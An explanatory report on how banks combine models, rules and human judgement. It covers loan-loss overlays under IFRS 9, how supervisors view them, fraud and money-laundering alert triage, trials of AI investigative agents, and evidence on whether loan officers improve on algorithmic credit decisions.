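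| Approve | A provisions committee, and the board's audit committee for large amounts | It records the £1.2 million, names an owner and sets a date for review |
| Review | The owner every quarter, with an independent check | They compare the sector's defaults with both the 2% and the 5% |
| Remove | The provisions committee | It releases the money, or has modellers build the risk into the model |

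Banks can easily count the same risk twice. Suppose the experts added three percentage points to the model's 2% PD to account for gas prices, but the model's downturn scenario already assumed high gas prices and accounts for one of those points. The right PD is then 4%, not 5%, and the overlay should be £0.8 million. The bank also double counts if it installs a new model that includes energy prices but keeps the old overlay.

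Removing an overlay needs as much scrutiny as approving one, because its release adds to profit. If a committee decides in advance what would end the overlay, such as six months of gas prices below a stated level, it is less able to time the release to boost profit in a weak quarter.

Practice is less consistent than the table shows. In the ECB's review, 65% of banks had a process for spotting new risks often enough and deciding on overlays. However, 44% did not describe a clear division of tasks, and finance and business staff had little or no part in the work. That left the risk department to propose overlays with few outside checks. The ECB rated the governance of only 30 banks as satisfactory. It wants accountants more involved, arguing that they have dealt for centuries with risks that statistics cannot capture.

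### How large overlays are now

Forvis Mazars calculated the average share of loan-loss provisions that came from overlays in its sample of large European banks:

| End of year | Share of provisions from overlays |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 12% |
| 2024 | 10% |
| 2025 | 9% |

Overlays rose as a share of provisions in 2021 mainly because other provisions shrank. Total provisions fell that year from 1.83% of loans to 1.53%, while overlays stayed at roughly 0.25% of loans. By the end of 2025, overlays had fallen to about 0.1% of loans.

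Individual banks also differ widely from the average. At the end of 2025, overlays made up between 3% and 8% of provisions at the five British banks, with an average of 6%. At the banks from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Ireland, they ranged from zero to 26% and averaged about 8%, with two Spanish banks counted as zero because they considered their overlays too small to disclose. One bank elsewhere reached 39%. At another, overlays reduced provisions by 3%, since experts can also conclude that a model is too pessimistic. The biggest overlays concerned economic uncertainty, especially over American tariffs, and the recalibration of models.

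The ECB found that overlays made up about a quarter of provisions at the end of 2023, with no sign of a decline, compared with the Forvis Mazars average of 12%. The ECB's figure is higher mainly because the ECB counted only provisions on performing loans. If a bank has provisions of £4 million on performing loans and £4 million on loans that have gone bad, a £1 million overlay on the performing loans is 25% of the provisions on those loans but 12.5% of all provisions. The two samples also contain different banks, so the figures can't show whether euro-area overlays have fallen since 2023 on the ECB's measure.

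All of these figures predate the war with Iran, which began in late February 2026 and almost doubled European gas prices. According to the European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), some EU banks seem to have increased their overlays in the first quarter, though part of the rise may have been seasonal. British banks reacted less visibly. Deloitte's *IFRS 9* update on the last quarter of 2025 described their adjustments as small but slightly up, mainly because of limitations in models and data. Deloitte found that average provisions relative to loans stayed broadly steady in the first quarter of 2026, and that banks varied in how they dealt with the war.

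### What supervisors ask for

In Britain, the main text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its fifth principle covers what a bank does when a model underperforms. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) summarises it as requiring policies for such cases and procedures for independently reviewing post-model adjustments. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework and the audit committee to receive reports on how well it works for financial reporting, according to its *SS1/23* (2023) page. After consulting banks, the PRA reworded another principle to acknowledge that adjustments are an important tool, according to its *PS6/23* (2023).

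In its September 2025 letter to finance directors, the PRA asks banks to make adjustments for every material risk their models miss, but also to rely less on material adjustments. Banks can do both by adding an overlay as soon as they find a gap, then improving the model so that it no longer needs the overlay. The PRA saw less progress on this for corporate lending than for retail. It also wants banks to monitor their estimates with and without adjustments, for separate groups of borrowers.

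The ECB is more comfortable with long-lasting overlays. It expects most banks to lack the data to model new risks properly for the foreseeable future, and it would rather they used an overlay than forced a risk into a model without relevant data. But it criticises about a third of banks for lacking a sound process and relying too much on purely subjective judgement. Some used one "umbrella" overlay for many different risks, which makes it impossible to tell which borrowers the money is for. The ECB wants banks to adjust probabilities of default and losses given default for particular groups, and to reflect those changes when they assign loans to stages.

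The PRA is mostly discussing longstanding defects in models, while the ECB is mostly discussing new risks, so their positions differ less than they first appear to. A bank can repair a model that lumps all retailers together, but there is no default data for a kind of war that has not happened before.

Supervisors have continued to press banks. The consultancy d-fine reports in *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) that the ECB's review and its later priorities oblige banks to act, and that new risks in provisions are a supervisory priority for 2026 to 2028. The ECB can require a bank to apply a specific provisioning policy. The accounting rules may also become clearer. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS 9, concluded from a review that the rules on expected losses work as intended. But according to Forvis Mazars, the board accepted that adjustments after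 the model are one area that could need clarification.

### The margin of conservatism in capital models

Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against unexpected losses. EU law requires these banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, because underestimating the probability of default (PD) would leave them with too little capital. The size of the margin depends on how wrong the estimates could be.

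The EBA's 2017 guidelines on estimating PDs and losses separate this margin from the correction of known errors. Suppose a model gives a PD of 2%, but the bank discovers that its older records left out about one default in twenty. It first corrects the estimate to 2.1%, its new best guess. Then it adds a margin for each of three sources of doubt:

| Step | PD |
|---|---|
| Best estimate after the correction | 2.1% |
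| Margin for flaws in data and methods, since the correction is itself uncertain | + 0.1 points |
| Margin for changes such as new lending standards | + 0.1 points |
| Margin for ordinary statistical error | + 0.2 points |
| PD for the capital calculation | 2.5% |

The margin can only make the estimate more cautious, whereas an overlay on provisions can raise or lower them. IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate, so a bank that reuses its capital model for provisions must remove the 0.4 points. It must also adjust the PD to current conditions, because capital models use long-run averages. Deliberate caution in provisions would make this year's profit too low and a later year's too high.

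The margin gives banks a reason to improve their models, since better data reduce the margin and therefore the capital requirement. Provisions can discourage banks from learning more. The ECB notes that the more a bank finds out about possible losses, the more it usually has to set aside, because loans can turn out much worse than expected but not much better.

### Do overlays predict losses or smooth profits?

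Experts decide the size of an overlay, so managers can use it to make profits look steadier. Suppose a bank earns £10 million before provisions in a good year and £6 million in a bad one, with provisions of £4 million in each year based on its model. Without an overlay, its profits would be £6 million and £2 million. If it adds an overlay of £1.2 million in the good year and releases it in the bad one, it reports £4.8 million and £3.2 million, which makes the bank look safer to investors than it is.

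The ECB looked for signs of earnings management at 51 banks at the end of 2023. It compared their profits before provisions with their provisions on performing loans, measuring both relative to the size of those loans. Banks with higher profits had significantly larger overlays, but provisions from models showed no relation to profit. The ECB concluded that banks had used overlays to manage their earnings, but said this was not an argument against overlays in general.

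Banks usually defend overlays by saying that models can't capture new risks without historical data, and the ECB accepts this. That explains why overlays exist, but not why more profitable banks have larger ones. The steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 could explain the link without profit smoothing. Banks with many variable-rate loans earned more, while their borrowers faced higher repayments, a risk that many older models did not include. Such banks would have had both high profits and good reason for large overlays. The ECB compared different banks on a single date, so it can't tell whether this or smoothing explains its result. It would be stronger evidence of smoothing if the same banks added overlays in their good years and released them in bad ones, whatever happened to their borrowers.

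In a 2012 study of banks in 27 countries, Robert Bushman and Christopher Williams found that market discipline over risk-taking was weaker when provisions smoothed earnings and stronger when they anticipated losses. They studied provisions under older accounting rules and did not look at overlays separately.

It is harder to establish whether overlays predict losses, partly because a sensible overlay can look unnecessary afterwards. For example, the experts might have reached 5% by assuming a one-in-three chance that the gas shortage lasts and the PD is 11%, and a two-in-three chance that it ends soon and the PD is 2%. If it ends soon, the sector's default rate matches the model's 2% and the bank releases the overlay, but that doesn't show the experts were wrong to make it.

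Checking many overlays together would help show whether bankers foresee disasters, but overlays from one crisis nearly all depend on the same event. The hundreds made in 2020 for the pandemic therefore provide little more evidence than one would. The fall in provisions afterwards isn't conclusive either, because public support prevented many defaults that banks had reason to expect.

A bank can learn more by comparing borrowers within the same crisis. If its experts single out glassmakers and bakeries as vulnerable to gas prices, it can check whether those firms later default more often than others with the same model PD. This tests whether the experts chose the right borrowers, even if the crisis turns out milder than they feared. The bank needs to keep both the model's original estimate and the adjusted one for each group, as the PRA now asks. Outsiders can't make the same comparison from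 the totals that banks usually publish.

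## How is the work on fraud and money-laundering alerts divided?

Banks also use models, rules and people to monitor payments, but the work differs from lending. A loan officer can think about an application overnight, while a bank has to release or stop a card payment almost at once. Fraud is much rarer than default, affecting perhaps one payment in a thousand. Fraudsters also change their methods when a bank starts blocking them, which few borrowers do. The software often produces only an alert, which a person has to investigate before the bank decides anything.

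### The route of a payment

Suppose the electrician pays £1,800 to a supplier she has never used. The bank's software first applies its policy rules. It compares the supplier's name with sanctions lists of people and companies the bank may not legally pay, and checks that the payment is within her daily limit. If the name resembles one on a list, an employee must check whether it is the same company, even if the payment's fraud score is low.

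The model then scores the payment using facts such as the amount, the device she used and the age of the supplier's account. The bank releases payments with low scores and blocks those with very high ones. The rest join a queue for an analyst, who may look through the customer's past payments or phone her.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) give one of the few detailed accounts of this division in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, which describes a large online retailer. The retailer used software to score card transactions from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approved those below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the ones in between, along with some that the retailer's rules picked out. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior analyst, who did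 more research or contacted the customer.

### From a money-laundering alert to a report

Money launderers disguise where criminal money came from. A single payment rarely reveals this, so the software looks for patterns over days or weeks, and staff have longer to investigate. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, a council of US bank supervisors, divides the work into five parts: finding unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report and watching for further activity. A small bank may assign several parts to one employee, while a large bank may have a department for each.

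Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash four times in ten days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so criminals sometimes split a larger sum into deposits just below that amount, which is called structuring. The bank's software raises an alert because it has a rule that flags repeated deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. A rule that flagged only daily totals above $10,000 would have missed these deposits, a gap that the FFIEC warns about.

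An analyst reviews the alert first, comparing the deposits with what the bank knows about the café. He closes the alert if he can explain them, for example because the café has just catered a festival. Otherwise he passes the case to an investigator, who looks at where the money went, who controls the account and whether it has caused alerts before. If she finds, for example, that the owner sent most of the cash to an unrelated company abroad the next day, she recommends a suspicious-activity report. A compliance officer then decides whether to file it with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

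The bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity or are an attempt to avoid the reporting rules. But FinCEN (2025), in answers it published with the bank supervisors, said that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. Staff therefore have to look beyond the pattern that set off the alert for either a further reason for suspicion or an innocent explanation. The bank generally has 30 days to report after it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

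FinCEN also said that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. If they choose to, a short statement is usually enough. These statements are useful because without a record of why alerts were closed, a bank can't check whether its analysts close the right ones. It gets little other feedback. Fraud victims usually complain, but successful money laundering doesn't lead to complaints to the bank, and the police may never say whether a report was useful. US law protects banks from civil liability for the reports they file, which gives cautious staff a reason to report doubtful cases.

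### One million payments

Most alerts are false even when the software is good. Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments. That produces 800 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so about 86% of the alerts are false.

```
True alerts:     1,000 × 80%    =    800
False alerts:  999,000 × 0.5%   =  4,995
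Share of alerts that are right  =    800 / 5,795  =  13.8%
```

The system wrongly flags only one honest payment in 200, but about six in seven of its alerts are false because there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one. If a tenth of payments were fraudulent, the same system would raise 80,000 true alerts and 4,500 false ones per million payments, so about 95% of its alerts would be right.

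Because fraud is rare, flagging fewer honest payments can raise the share of correct alerts more than catching more fraud does. If the system caught every fraud but still flagged 0.5% of honest payments, the share would rise only to 17%. If it still caught 80% of fraud but flagged half as many honest payments, the share would rise to 24%.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates staffing needs by assuming that each alert takes 20 minutes to review and that an analyst has six productive hours a day. The 5,795 alerts would then take 1,932 hours, or 322 working days for one analyst. At a hypothetical volume of payments, the study's machine-learning system would raise about 255 alerts a day, which 12 to 14 analysts could review. A set of rules would raise about 533,000 a day and require nearly 30,000 analysts, so staff could review only a small and possibly arbitrary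 selection.

A bank can shorten the queue by raising the score at which the system sends an alert, but it will then miss more fraud. In the table below, the middle row shows the system described above, and the other two rows show how it might perform at different thresholds.

| Alert threshold | Frauds caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 999 | 38% | 533 |
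| Middle | 800 | 4,995 | 14% | 1,932 |
| Low | 900 | 19,980 | 4% | 6,960 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 200 more frauds and takes seven analyst hours for each. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 100, but takes 50 hours for each. If an analyst hour costs £30, the second change is worthwhile only if those 100 frauds would cost the bank more than £1,500 each on average, before counting the annoyance to honest customers whose payments it delays.

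A lender with too few loan officers can narrow its referral band, but the FFIEC tells US examiners that banks should not set the volume of money-laundering alerts solely to suit their existing staff. A bank with a backlog of alerts may therefore have to hire people or improve its system before it raises its alert threshold. It can test the threshold by investigating a random sample of activity just below it. If many of those cases are suspicious, the threshold is too high.

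The low share of true alerts also makes it hard to keep analysts attentive and to measure their work. An analyst who closed all 5,795 alerts unread would be right 86% of the time but stop no fraud. A team that recognised 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones would stop 720 frauds and block about 250 honest payments. Of the 280 frauds that would still get through, 200 would never reach an analyst, so better reviewing could not stop them. To measure how often analysts miss the frauds they do review, a bank can add old cases with known answers to the queue and count how many frauds the analysts recognise.

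Financial-crime teams spend about 27% of their hours on false alerts on average, according to figures from the software company Nasdaq Verafin cited in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026). That is well below the share of alerts that are false, six in seven, perhaps because analysts close many false alerts quickly and spend longer on the real ones.

### Why banks keep rules beside the model

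Banks keep rules in fraud control partly for the same reasons as in lending. Rules suit legal duties, and experts can write them before a model has enough cases to learn from. If criminals start using stolen cards to buy gift cards from one website, an expert can write a rule against those purchases the same day.

Another reason is that staff can explain a rule to an examiner. In its manual, the FFIEC expects managers to document their filters and thresholds, be able to explain them, and have someone independent validate the system. It also expects senior approval for most changes, which slows rule-writing a little. The manual is separate from the 2021 US statement on money-laundering models, which supervisors have withdrawn.

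Rules can also catch suspicious activity that systems miss when they compare customers with their own past. A business that cashes cheques normally withdraws large amounts of cash to pay its customers. If one has always deposited large amounts instead, its latest deposit will look normal to such a system. An expert who knows the trade can write a rule that flags the deposit.

Fraud rules go out of date, as lending rules do, and they also pile up because experts add one after each new scam. Suppose rule A flags 100 frauds and 400 honest payments, while rule B flags 80 frauds and 600 honest payments. If A already flags 78 of B's frauds and 100 of B's honest payments, removing B would let through two more frauds and spare 500 honest payments.

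With hundreds of rules, nobody can test every combination. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and Bravo, 2020) describes software that measures what each rule contributes and searches for a better set, using penalties that the bank chooses for each kind of mistake. The software has to account for the rules' different actions and priorities, because removing a rule that approves a payment may let a lower-priority rule decline it. On two real clients' systems, it kept the original performance with about half of the rules on one and a fifth on the other.

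Software can both remove rules and write new ones. A decision tree sorts payments through a series of questions, so each path can become a rule, such as "new payee, more than £1,000 and a device first seen today". *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) selects paths that flag very few honest payments. The resulting rules often matched or beat the original trees at low rates of false alerts, and did better than rules that experts had tuned by hand. Most of the researchers behind both systems work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

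These results suggest that experts should spend less time tuning numbers for familiar frauds and more on new ones. Experts also need to check the rules that the software marks for deletion. A rule may have caught nothing this year because criminals know about it and avoid triggering it, and a sanctions rule has to stay even if it never finds a match.

### Analysts with and without the model's score

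Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested whether the model's score helped them. Both used real card transactions from the online retailer, chosen from the range where the model was least certain. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

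The first experiment, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with the true fraud rate for these uncertain cases, 15%, and let analysts pass a case to a senior colleague. The ranges in the table cover three methods of producing explanations.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: correct | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: correct | 2022: seconds per case |
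|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 |

In 2021 the score made analysts faster, but their accuracy was barely better than chance. In 2022 it made them both faster and more accurate. The artificial sample may explain the difference. Half of its transactions were fraudulent, so analysts who expect mostly legitimate ones will approve too many, and a mid-range score may make this more likely.

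Accuracy is a poor measure here anyway. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were under any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured lost revenue, counting a missed fraud as three times the value of the transaction and a wrongly declined customer as 0.8 times. The analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue with the data alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that chance could explain. If frauds and honest purchases are equally large, approving everything would lose about 13%, so the analysts saved money despite being less accurate.

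The researchers added ten minutes for each case an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts did this in 2.2% of cases with the score and 5.9% without it, a difference that would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. The score mainly made analysts more willing to decide alone, and reduced their own reading time much less.

In a 2022 experiment, explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve their decisions. Explanations that listed random or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp, gave about the same results. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, against 24% with the score alone. A bank that asked its staff whether they liked the explanations would have wrongly concluded that they improved decisions.

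Three analysts are too few to represent a profession. They also saw the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes. The analysts worked for a retailer and dealt with purchases, not bank transfers.

Later work has tested written summaries in place of lists of facts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. One model ranks the accounts, and a language model summarises why each alert looks risky. When three full-time analysts used the system live for a month, over 89% of alerts were worth pursuing, compared with 61% under the earlier rules. The analysts said the summaries drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. They also suggested watching some low-value alerts for a few weeks instead of dismissing them, since the accounts involved often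 become mule accounts in that time.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the better ranking from that of the written summaries. A persuasive summary could also make an analyst more likely to judge an alert worthwhile, which would raise the 89% without catching any more mules. The figure also leaves out the mules the system missed. Most larger tests, such as those by Alves and colleagues, have used simulated analysts, which don't read summaries.

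### AI agents as investigators

Investigators spend much of their time collecting records from separate systems, and banks have begun to give this work to AI agents. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says agents have halved the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). If agents also halved the time spent on the 20-minute alerts above, the queue of 5,795 would take 966 hours instead of 1,932.

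In May 2026, FIS, which supplies software to banks, announced an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models (FIS, 2026). When a case opens, the agent collects evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of crime and links each conclusion to its source. Investigators still make every decision. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were helping to develop the agent, and FIS planned a wider release in the second half of the year. FIS, as the seller, forecast that the agent would cut investigations to minutes, but this claim was not based on results from either bank.

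AI agents also draft the text of suspicious-activity reports. In the design described in *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), investigators edit and validate each draft, and the system records their changes to improve later ones. Those edits matter because experts gave the system's analysis of transactions an average of 3.5 out of 5.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a way to make the agent's reasoning easier to check. The language model must cite its evidence and list any contradictory or missing evidence. Software then changes a fact and runs the case again. If the model recommended investigating the café because of its transfers abroad, removing those transfers should weaken the recommendation. If nothing changes, the stated reason probably didn't produce the result.

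The largest recent test suggests that agents still need this kind of checking. Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, tested 14 models on 79 first-review cases. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and leave an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the cases, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 40% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 37%.

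Across all models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. The average pass rate fell to 13% when a case involved ten or more other parties. For 11 of the models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than errors in the data. Eight models missed cases that needed escalation more often than they escalated harmless ones.

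With only 79 cases, differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The human decisions may also contain mistakes, so a model that agrees with them 65% of the time may be right more or less often than that. The pattern of errors still matters for how a bank divides the work, because an agent that finds the warning signs but draws the wrong conclusion can be useful for collecting evidence, provided an investigator looks at the evidence before reading the agent's recommendation.

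Researchers know less about how well people and agents work together. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes one agent system for card fraud whose developers ran 500 investigations. They measured whether it recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently, but not its cost per decision or how well it worked when criminals tried to fool it. The review also calls for tests of whether investigators accept agents' work too readily.

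KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* states that regulators won't accept AI as the final decision-maker on a case. It also reports that AI agents are eliminating 80% to 90% of false alerts in sanctions screening. Closing an alert is also a final decision, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless a person confirms each closure.

Suppose an agent closes 85% of the 4,995 false fraud alerts without review, and closes 5% of the 800 true ones by mistake. Analysts then have 1,509 alerts to read instead of 5,795, and about half of them are real. But the 4,286 alerts that nobody has read include 40 frauds. If the bank checks a random 300 of those alerts, it can expect to find about three of the frauds, so it would need months of checks to learn whether the agent was getting worse.

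## Do loan officers improve on the model's decisions?

A bank can compare a model working alone with an officer working alone, or it can check whether an officer who has seen the model's results improves on them. Suppose a model decides 85 out of 100 applications correctly and an officer working alone decides 80 correctly. The officer is less accurate but may still improve on the model's decisions. If the officer sees the model's results and changes seven of them, five for the better and two for the worse, together they get 88 right. If only two of the seven changes are for the better, they get 82 right, and the bank would have done better to use the model's decisions unchanged.

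### Officers against software

The best evidence comparing software's lending decisions with people's comes from American car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a lender that randomly sent each application either to software or to human underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

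Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) gave more detail in slides for a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The lender, one of the ten largest in the business, received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans. Profitability was 26.4% on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's. The software's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies that about 23.5% of the underwriters' borrowers defaulted. These were risky borrowers, so the results may not apply to a bank whose customers nearly all repay.

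The software also charged 0.44 points more interest. That helps explain its profits but not its lower default rate, since higher repayments should cause more defaults. Najafzadeh Khoei (2026), in *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimates that each extra point of interest raises the default rate on US car loans by 0.41 points. On that estimate, the software's pricing added about 0.2 points to its default rate, which was still 1.6 points lower.

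Random assignment gave the underwriters and the software the same mix of applicants, but they approved different people. The lender can't see whether the people each side refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem). It can still tell which side made more money by adding up the profit on all the applications each side received, counting refusals as zero, which profit per loan doesn't show. If the underwriters lent $1 million and earned $264,000, the software had to lend about $907,000 to earn the same.

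The software and the underwriters did about equally well on safe, simple loans. The gap was wider for risky borrowers and for loans whose outcome was hard to predict. Among borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, the software's loans were 4.2 points more profitable than the underwriters', compared with 1.8 points among other borrowers.

One explanation is that people struggle to combine many recorded facts, or hard information. Miao Liu's 2022 study of a small-business lender in China found that a machine-learning model did better than loan officers for this reason. According to the summary in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), officers used fewer facts than the model, gave more weight to striking ones and tended to assume that risk changes at a steady rate with each fact. Risk often changes unevenly. A rise in debt payments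 from 10% to 20% of income may hardly matter, while a rise from 40% to 50% can leave a borrower unable to cope with one bad month. Liu's model did not make actual lending decisions, so its advantage is an estimate from the lender's past loans, which leave out everyone the officers refused.

The other explanation is incentives. The car lender charged more and required an exception when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, for example more than $25,000 for a $20,000 car. Underwriters also competed with other lenders for each loan, and they could try to win a risky borrower by offering a low rate just below the limit. They appear to have done this. Just below the limit, underwriters' borrowers were riskier and paid less interest, and their default rate after three years was eight percentage points higher than that of the software's borrowers.

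Part of the software's advantage therefore depends on how the lender paid its underwriters. If it had paid them for loans that customers repaid, the gap might have been smaller. The experiment also did not test how underwriters decide when they see the software's recommendation first, because the lender gave each application to either the software or an underwriter.

### Letting staff adjust the score

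In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when people can change a model's recommendation more easily. The 428 companies in the experiment sold goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the buyer pay later. All of them used Credit2B, a platform whose model predicts late payment and recommends a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half the companies a slider for raising or lowering the limit, and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation, though they did not have to follow it.

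Companies with the slider began to depart further from the recommendations than those without it, and their customers' payment records and credit scores improved relative to the other group's. But the reduction in credit risk came only from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no clear difference for listed customers or for private ones on social media. A supplier may know, for example, that a small workshop pays late every January and always catches up by March, which no database records. If the workshop has an active social media page, the model apparently has enough information without the supplier's knowledge.

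When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more orders. That could be a sensible trade-off. The model was designed only to predict late payment, so a company that accepted some late payment in return for sales would look like a poor judge of credit, even if it made more money.

The experiment measures the effect of extra discretion, since people made the final decision in both groups. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in most lending, because the platform collects payment records from many suppliers and can often see how a customer pays the others after one supplier cuts its limit. Those records can't show how the customer would have handled a larger limit. One of the two measures of success, the later credit score, comes from the platform's model, so it misses whatever the model misses. The test was too short to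 show long-run effects. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, where officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers from other firms and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations. A new 24% cap on its interest rates meant it could no longer charge very risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. It also wanted to reach a broader range of customers, for whom recorded data might be a poorer guide.

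The AI uses gradient boosting and more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender assigns each application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, sets the terms and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers set a credit limit of 161,846 yuan and an interest rate of 14.5%, while the AI recommended 126,947 yuan and 18.2%.

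The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, and would have earned an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. The officers' contribution averaged 0.2% of the amount lent, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2%. Officers reduced the profit on 43% of the loans.

These figures don't include the officers' pay. An extra 1,044 yuan on each of the 18,490 loans comes to about 800,000 yuan per officer, which would probably cover their pay. It is much less certain that the officers were responsible for the extra 1,044 yuan.

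### Would the AI have earned less?

Random assignment makes the officers comparable with one another. But the AI decided no applications alone, so the calculation of the profit it would have made depends on several assumptions.

Chen and colleagues assume that customers borrow in proportion to their credit limit. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the customer borrowed 100,000 yuan. They therefore assume that the customer would have borrowed 50,000 yuan on the AI's terms. The last row of the table is calculated without this assumption.

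| Terms | Amount borrowed (yuan) | Profit (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's terms | 100,000 | 5,933 |
| AI's terms, borrowing in proportion to the limit | 50,000 | 3,491 |
| AI's terms, borrowing the same amount | 100,000 | 6,982 |

The AI's limit would have allowed the customer to borrow the full 100,000 yuan. In that case the officer reduced the profit by 1.0% of the loan instead of raising it by 2.4%. The researchers defend their assumption by showing that customers with higher limits borrow more. But an officer may give a higher limit to someone who has asked for more money, so this doesn't show that a lower limit would have reduced borrowing.

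The calculation also ignores what the lender could do with money that the AI would not have lent. Based on the average figures, the AI's terms earned about 9.5 yuan per 100 yuan of credit limit, and the officers' terms earned about 8.1. The officers made more in total because they offered more credit, which benefits a lender with plenty of money and too few customers. But if the lender could have lent the difference to other customers on the AI's terms, it would have earned more by following the AI.

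The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the approved loans. Chen and colleagues assume that the lender would otherwise have lent this money to other people at the previous month's average rate. The next problem is that officers set that average, and they charge less than the AI recommends. This lowers the AI's average rate in the calculation from 18.2% to 16.4%. In the paper's regressions, each percentage point added to the AI's rate lowers the officers' contribution by 0.4% to 0.5% of the loan. If the calculation used the AI's recommended rates throughout, the officers' average contribution would fall from a gain of 0.2% to a loss of roughly 0.5%. This assumes that customers would have paid those rates, though some would surely have gone to a competitor.

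The researchers also assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. For loans the AI would have rejected, this leaves out the benefit of avoiding a bad borrower. If the borrower repaid only 80% of the loan, the researchers assume the imaginary replacement would have repaid 80% too. The error may be small, because the lender usually recovers what it lends in the end. However, about 16% of the loans fell more than ten days behind, and the profit figures leave out the cost of pursuing late payments.

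Some errors in the calculation favour the AI. It ignores the effect of the AI's higher interest rates on defaults, which would have added almost a percentage point to the default rate if Chinese businesses reacted to rates as American car buyers do. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with different assumptions, but only to check when officers help, not whether they help on average. The positive average effect is weak evidence that the officers did better than the AI.

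Privacy law prevents the lender from keeping records of rejected applications, so the study covers only loans that officers approved. These selective labels also hide any case where an officer rejected a bad loan that the AI had recommended, though the lender says its officers rarely reject loans the AI recommends.

### When officers helped and when they did harm

Chen and colleagues learned more from comparing loans, because many of the errors in the AI's estimated profit should affect all loans similarly. The table shows how the officers' contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent, varied with the circumstances of the loan. The last column assumes that customers borrow the same amount whatever their limit, up to the AI's limit. "Unclear" marks effects that chance could easily explain.

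| Circumstance | Share of loans | Borrowing rises with the limit | Borrowing stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.29 | Unclear |
| Comment covers the business's prospects | 14% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.36 | Unclear |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Customer or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.16 | +0.14 |
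| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.17 | −0.89 |
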